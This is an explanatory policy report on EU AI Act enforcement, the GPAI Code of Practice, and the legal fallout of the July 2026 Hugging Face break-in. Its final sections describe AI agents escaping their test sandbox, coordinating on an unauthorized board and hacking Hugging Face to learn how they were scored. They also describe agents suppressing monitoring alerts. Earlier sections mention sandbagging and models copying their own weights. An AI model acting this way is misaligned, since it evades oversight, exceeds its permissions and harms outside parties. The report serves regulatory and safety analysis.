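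### What the Commission can do

The Commission can enforce these duties through a series of increasingly severe measures, which Christoph (2026) describes in detail in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Act assigns some of these measures to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and others to the Commission itself.

If officials suspect that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, they can demand the provider's test records and other documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, without first showing that the documents were inadequate.

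The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. In 2026 it adopted a separate regulation with detailed rules for these evaluations. The power to examine a model directly is important because a company's documents may accurately describe tests that missed the danger.

If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, Article 93 allows the Commission to require better safeguards. In the most serious cases, the Commission can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

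Withdrawal would work well for a model that runs on the provider's servers, but it would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Evaluation before release is therefore especially important for these models.

The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, its existing discussions with providers about their safety practices, as "a first tool of choice." It says that "nothing changes in August" in this respect, except that the discussions may intensify. It would use its formal powers when the dialogues prove insufficient. Dialogue can resolve honest misunderstandings faster than litigation, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a private dialogue has made a model safer.

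According to the European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with providers can also report violations to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a GPAI model have a separate channel for reporting its provider.

### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with almost no sales could still face a fine of up to €15 million.

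The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- ignores a request for information or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access for an evaluation

Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. Article 101 contains no such lower maximum, so a provider gains nothing by hiding evidence of a violation instead of admitting it. A provider that took reasonable care but misjudged a risk may have a defense, because the Commission must find intent or negligence.

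When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Before deciding, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The amendment is best known for postponing the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, those rules now start in August 2028.

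The omnibus did not postpone the rules for GPAI models. It left the classification rules, providers' duties, the fines and the Commission's powers over models unchanged. Wilson Sonsini notes that enforcement began on August 2 as planned.

The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The omnibus also confirms that following a code, unlike following a harmonized standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so a provider that signs the Code can still be in breach of Article 55.

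The largest change for the AI Office is that it now supervises many AI *systems* as well as models. These include most systems where the same company or corporate group provides both the system and its underlying GPAI model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 do not include such inspections. An investigation of a chatbot might therefore uncover evidence about the model behind it, though the Office would need valid grounds to investigate the chatbot itself.

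### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Critics already considered the office responsible for this new work too small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official replied that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees to help with enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

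The two accounts are compatible. Touzet's figure is close to the size of the compliance team, but judging a provider's tests also takes the safety team's expertise. The two teams have 72 people together, and would have 110 if all 38 proposed employees joined them. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources," but subject to the normal budget process, so it does not guarantee any money.

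Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on them. Seventy-two people could examine a few providers closely, especially with help from outside experts, but they would struggle if they also had to investigate hundreds of chatbots or if several models needed urgent evaluation at once.

US political pressure, as well as staffing, may constrain enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." Many of the leading providers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar reaction. SaferAI and other groups have urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve." Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

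## The EU Code of Practice on safety and security

The Code of Practice turns the general duties in Article 55 into steps that begin during a model's development and continue after its release. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with catastrophic risk. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

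### Legal standing and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed on August 1, 2025, that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

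Companies that do not sign the Code must prove compliance by other adequate means. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when assessing those means. A company that does not sign can therefore expect to explain why its own methods work as well as the Code's.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety and security chapter requires little or nothing of them.

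### The framework and the risks to assess

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on January 4, 2027 that it is training its first model with systemic risk, which it plans to release on June 1. The company has four weeks from the notification, until February 1, to approve a safety framework. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If it wanted to release the model sooner, it would have to approve the framework at least two weeks before the release.

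The framework describes how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as the model becomes more capable, and who is responsible for each task. It also sets points during training at which the company will run quick tests. The company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. These forecasts could give the AI Office time to prepare, although they depend on the company's own assumptions.

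The company must always assess four risks:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging
- **loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- **cyber offense:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers

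The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The company decides which of these meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, then writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. For biological weapons, it might write one scenario about a novice working alone and another about a trained biologist with a laboratory, because a model could help them in different ways.

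### Testing the model

To analyze each risk, the company combines tests of the model with other evidence, such as past incidents and interviews with experts. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior. Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could. If criminals could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, a test that only asks it questions in a chat window is too weak. Testers must also minimize the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse because it detects a test.

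Evaluators need enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Evaluators also need enough time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test, and a new or difficult test may need longer. With 20 business days, evaluators would need something close to the final model by about May 4 for a release on June 1.

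Besides running its own tests, a company must usually have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with adequate access and time. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code waives this requirement if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. It also waives it if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can then still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

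The second exception could become important if too few evaluators qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. In late 2026 the office was also seeking experts' advice on "embedded evaluations," according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

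The company next does *risk modeling*, tracing how the model could lead to harm in each scenario. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate."

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company compares its findings with the *systemic risk tiers* defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every company assesses, but the company can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

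The company must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. Suppose its framework requires stronger safeguards if novices using the model complete 40% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. In the tests, they complete 34%, but later work on the company's previous models showed that its tests had understated those models' abilities by up to eight percentage points. With a margin of eight points, the company has to treat the result as 42% and add the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so another company might use three points and treat the same result as 37%.

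Under the Code, a company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and then identify, analyze and judge the risks again. It may also have to restrict access to the model, delay its release or withdraw it from the market.

### Safety and security measures

Safety measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do and giving only vetted users access at first. These measures must withstand deliberate attacks, and the company must consider how it will release the model. One of the Code's examples is withholding the weights at first, while the company learns how people use the model.

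The company must also set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop, including at least outside groups without state backing and hostile insiders. The Code describes the outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include AI models, which might try to copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work.

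This minimum does not mention foreign intelligence services, but the goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. A leading developer could hardly claim that no government would be interested in its weights.

An appendix lists security measures, such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks and isolated environments for running models. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It does not need to meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model.

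### The Model Report

Before releasing the model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It includes:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that would no longer be true
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers
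- how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models
- how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months

The random samples could help officials interpret test scores. A score of 20% might mean that a model lacks an ability, that it refused most of the questions, or that it had a faulty tool. An official who reads the samples may be able to tell which, and can request more.

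The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, which would be June 22 in the example. By the release, the Office would then have only an interim report with the company's reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks. It might not see the test results until people had been using the model for three weeks.

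The Code does not require the Office to approve a Model Report before release. The report is tied to a release, though other parts of the Code apply earlier. The Code counts a company's own use of a model as "use," so the rule about acceptable risk seems to cover a model kept inside the company. But a company that never released the model could argue that it did not owe the Office a Model Report.

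### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Companies often release a model in several sizes, and repeating every step of the Code for each one would be wasteful. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic has shown that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less to do for those two.

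To use this exemption, the company needs a *safe reference model* that it knows well. That model must usually have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company must not foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model. The new model must score about the same as the reference model or lower on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think it is riskier. A company that meets these conditions for a given risk does not have to hire external evaluators for that risk.

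A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. This could exempt a new model based on an old one whose risks the company never properly examined. But the new model's capabilities could not exceed the older model's in any way that materially raised the risk, so the most dangerous models are unlikely to be exempted this way.

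### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the company keeps looking for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules protect evaluators whose findings the company dislikes, but the company still chooses who gets access.

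For its most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, so the first update in the example would be due by December 1. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. The company must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and a near miss can be enough. The AI Office may therefore learn that a model tried to evade its developer's controls even if the attempt failed and no incident report was due.

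The deadlines for an initial incident report depend on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

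Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion is enough if the connection is reasonably likely. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days after resolving the incident.

The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them separately, and the Act's definition prevails where the two differ. A company whose model weights were stolen could argue that nobody had yet suffered a harm the Act recognizes, while the AI Office could reply that the theft itself was serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents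 may not be.

### Responsibility inside the company and publication

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. A company can meet this requirement by assigning them as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and does not run research or products.
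- An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the whole system is adequate and reports to the board or independent body.

Smaller companies can use a simpler structure. Separating these roles matters most when a launch is near, because a head of product who also decided whether the risk was acceptable would have an obvious reason to say it was. Some companies may need to change a lot, since internal audit was one of the weakest areas in SaferAI's review of their frameworks.

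The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture." Signs of this include staff feeling able to challenge decisions and the company not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyzes these requirements using practices from other safety-critical industries. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

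The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. For similarly safe or safer models, it does not have to publish a Model Report summary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has followed the Code.

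### Whether developers set their own bar

The Code's main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies each have a measurable tier, a written justification and a safety margin, and both find that their models help novices complete 34% of the same laboratory task. The company that set its threshold at 30% adds safeguards, while the one that set it at 50% releases its model without them.

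GovAI finds that companies also have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they report, and that they use different methods, baselines and formats. The AI Office may therefore struggle to compare models. It also finds that companies pay less consistent attention to trusted access programs, which give selected users different access from the public. Safeguards that work on the public version of a model may not protect the version those users receive.

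Defenders of the Code can reply that a company has to justify its threshold to a regulator. The tiers must be "appropriate," which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it would fail that test. The framework as a whole must be at least state of the art, so a company whose standards fall behind its competitors' can be challenged. External evaluators make it harder for the company to base its decision on a favorable in-house test. The Commission can also reject the company's reasoning and use its enforcement powers.

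These replies show that a company cannot choose any standard of acceptable risk it likes. They are less convincing about whether the standard will be strict enough, because the AI Office may receive the company's reasoning only on the day of release and has no published maximum risk to compare it with. The Office could improve this without rewriting the Code by publishing, for each of the four specified risks, a common format for reporting tests and examples of results it would normally consider unacceptable without strong safeguards. Companies could still argue that their model was different, but they would all have to start from the same examples.

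### Whether the Code is too burdensome

Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation (Kroet, 2025), and it argued that Europe was on the wrong path. The US administration also criticized the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi reported this criticism on the day the first signatories became public.

xAI's complaint was narrower. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes the company as calling other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation," while it agreed to sign the safety chapter. Its position is therefore poor evidence that this chapter asks too much.

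The burden is still considerable. A company that released a more capable model every two months might spend four weeks of each cycle on evaluations, and it would also have to write the report and find external testers. It could do some of the work during training and reuse earlier assessments that were still appropriate. But it would be under strong pressure to shorten the tests, especially if a competitor that did not follow the Code was moving faster.

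Leading companies already did some of this work voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with excerpts from companies' public documents. These precedents make it harder to call the measures unrealistic, but they do not show that every company follows them or that doing so for every major release would be cheap. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the Code's main benefit is that it gives companies a powerful additional incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

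The objection is stronger for companies behind the frontier. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. A company with the fiftieth-best model might then need external evaluators for a system that adds little to the danger already posed by better ones.

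The chairs therefore want the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capabilities, and create a quick way for companies to show that their models pose no systemic risk. These changes would reduce the burden without weakening the rules for the most capable models. The chairs also recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, compared with the 38 it reported in 2026. A larger unit could answer companies' questions faster and check their reports more closely.

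### What "state of the art" means

The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for evaluating, modeling and estimating risk. Its glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice, but does not name particular methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which risk-modeling methods qualify.

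They compare two leading proposals. The first divides an attack into steps and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. For example, suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 20 times a year. It has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, and a successful attack causes €100 million in damage:

20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × €100 million = €20 million a year

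If a new model raises the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate of the second step to 40%, the expected damage rises to €60 million:

30 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × €100 million = €60 million a year

The model's contribution is the difference, €40 million a year. The company can see that a safeguard against the second step would remove much of the increase. In practice, each input is a range instead of a single number, and experts have to judge how a benchmark score would change it.

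The second proposal uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. This makes it easier to include defenses and represent steps that depend on each other. For instance, a model that is good at finding software flaws may also be good at exploiting them. However, the network can quickly require more probabilities than anyone can estimate well, and a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving their security after an attack.

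Engineers have used related methods in nuclear power since the 1970s. They work best when people can list in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues also point out that good historical data are scarce and that incident records often omit AI's role.

Their criticism applies to the tiers at the center of the Code, which must be based on capabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that a capability is only a source of risk. The danger also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. The Code allows companies to add risk estimates to their tiers, and combining the two seems sensible for now. Capability tests provide a measurable trigger, and risk models help show whether that trigger is set at the right level.

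Methods for both are changing quickly. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with rare emergency updates and continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews. Guidance on risk modeling is especially necessary because a company cannot tell from the Code which method the Office would accept.

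## How the laws applied to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An August investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI reported in August that a research model it used only internally carried out most of the attack, with its GPT-5.6 Sol model also involved. Hugging Face dated the attack to July 11, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved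 party's systems entirely on their own.

### Whether it was a catastrophic risk

The break-in closely resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far short of the definition's minimum. As far as is known, the attack injured nobody, and the financial damage seems to have been limited.

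That does not settle the question, because the definition covers what a model might do. Hundreds of agents attacked a technology company for about two and a half days without anyone telling them to. If similar agents attacked a hospital network or a payment system, people could die or the losses could be enormous. After July, OpenAI could hardly call such an event unforeseeable. The break-in was evidence of a catastrophic risk, even though it was not itself a catastrophe. SB 53 required OpenAI to address such risks in its framework, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

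OpenAI also had to send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. CyberScoop reports that, by OpenAI's account, the behavior that led to the breach had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Summaries are due every three months by default, so one may well have come due between then and the breach. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI missed the signs, it could not have included them in a summary. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders do not know what OpenAI wrote.

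All of this assumes that the models' training exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it used to train either model.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was one of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) rules out the three kinds that require actual harm. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, has to meet three conditions.

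First, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena find this arguable. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which looks like cheating. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. An agent can also get past a control without deceiving the people who set it up.

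Second, the deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks. The exclusion would cover a honeypot test but should not cover an unplanned attack on a real company.

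Third, the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the incident injured nobody, cost little and was far from a mass disaster. They wrote in July, before the detailed reports came out. In its August report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and described the agents' abilities as a critical shift in security. Having written this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk. The deception condition now looks like the weaker point in the case for mandatory reporting.

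Other incidents may fit the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hiding an alert from a developer is much closer to deception than breaking into another company is. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply.

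Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to resolve all these disputed points before it owes the state a report, even though the report is supposed to supply the information needed to resolve them. They would make reporting depend on how much the government could learn from an event, and good candidates would include unexpected behavior, advanced biological or cyber abilities, and security failures. New York and Illinois use the same list of incidents as California, so the same break-in in 2027 would raise the same doubts there. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have fit the break-in better, because it covered autonomous behavior that nobody had requested.

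### What OpenAI told the state

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report with Cal OES. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may or may not have included Cal OES. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. Hugging Face said it had itself reported the attack to law enforcement.

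If the break-in qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by August 5 at the latest, counting from OpenAI's announcement. The Cal OES official testified in August that it did not qualify. That testimony would not bind a court, but it makes a penalty for failing to report unlikely.

The public learned of the incident because Hugging Face noticed the attack and both it and OpenAI chose to disclose it. If the agents had broken into a firm with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have found out. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no similar events at the time, but KQED points out that this does not mean they had none.

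In July state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI called for a stronger law, asking California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Three months later, the state accused OpenAI of neglecting monitoring that the company's framework already called for.

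### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also claimed that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal category for conditions that endanger the community, such as pollution.

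The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment with too little oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI has disclosed only 28. The alleged targets include databases of widely used code, information websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report these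 incidents either, and the state learned the total through its own investigation.

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. In its complaint, California accuses the company of providing little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state seeks an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, and the profits from the practices at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

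The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, each defendant would owe $44 million. The court could also count misleading statements, perhaps separately for each person who received them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

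Some evidence supports the first point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, and that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a shared problem is a weak defense to a claim of foreseeable harm, because if every laboratory knew that agents might escape, OpenAI had more reason to prepare.

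OpenAI may do better by challenging the nuisance claim. A public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and so far the known victims are particular organizations. The state answers that the danger extends to anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection. California courts have been open to ambitious nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld one against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was harmful.

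### Why the state used older law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, but a violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, since such a claim can rest on a violation of another statute.

The state had possible grounds for an SB 53 claim. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. If that is true, OpenAI broke its own framework, which violates SB 53 even if no harm results. The alleged false assurances could also violate SB 53 if they concerned catastrophic risk.

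California probably chose the older laws over SB 53 largely because of their remedies. SB 53 offers the state little except penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Under the older laws, the state also avoids having to argue over whether the models exceeded 10^26 operations or whether the danger was catastrophic. The choice therefore does not mean the state accepts that OpenAI complied with SB 53, but it suggests that California's frontier AI law was less useful than the older laws when a frontier model attacked someone.

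Older law also has disadvantages. A nuisance case can take years, and a developer cannot tell from a general ban on unreasonable danger how secure a test environment must be. Bonta is in effect asking a court to decide after the fact whether OpenAI took enough care. SB 1047 would have provided for something similar, but developers would have known in advance what to write down, test and secure.

The suit may also be less exposed to federal preemption than SB 53, because the FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in force. OpenAI could still argue that an order dictating how it monitors and reports on its models amounted to a preempted rule.

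### The EU's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

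Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into the summer's incidents public on October 14. The inquiry concerns both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

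Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in Dublin the same day that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. A few days earlier she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

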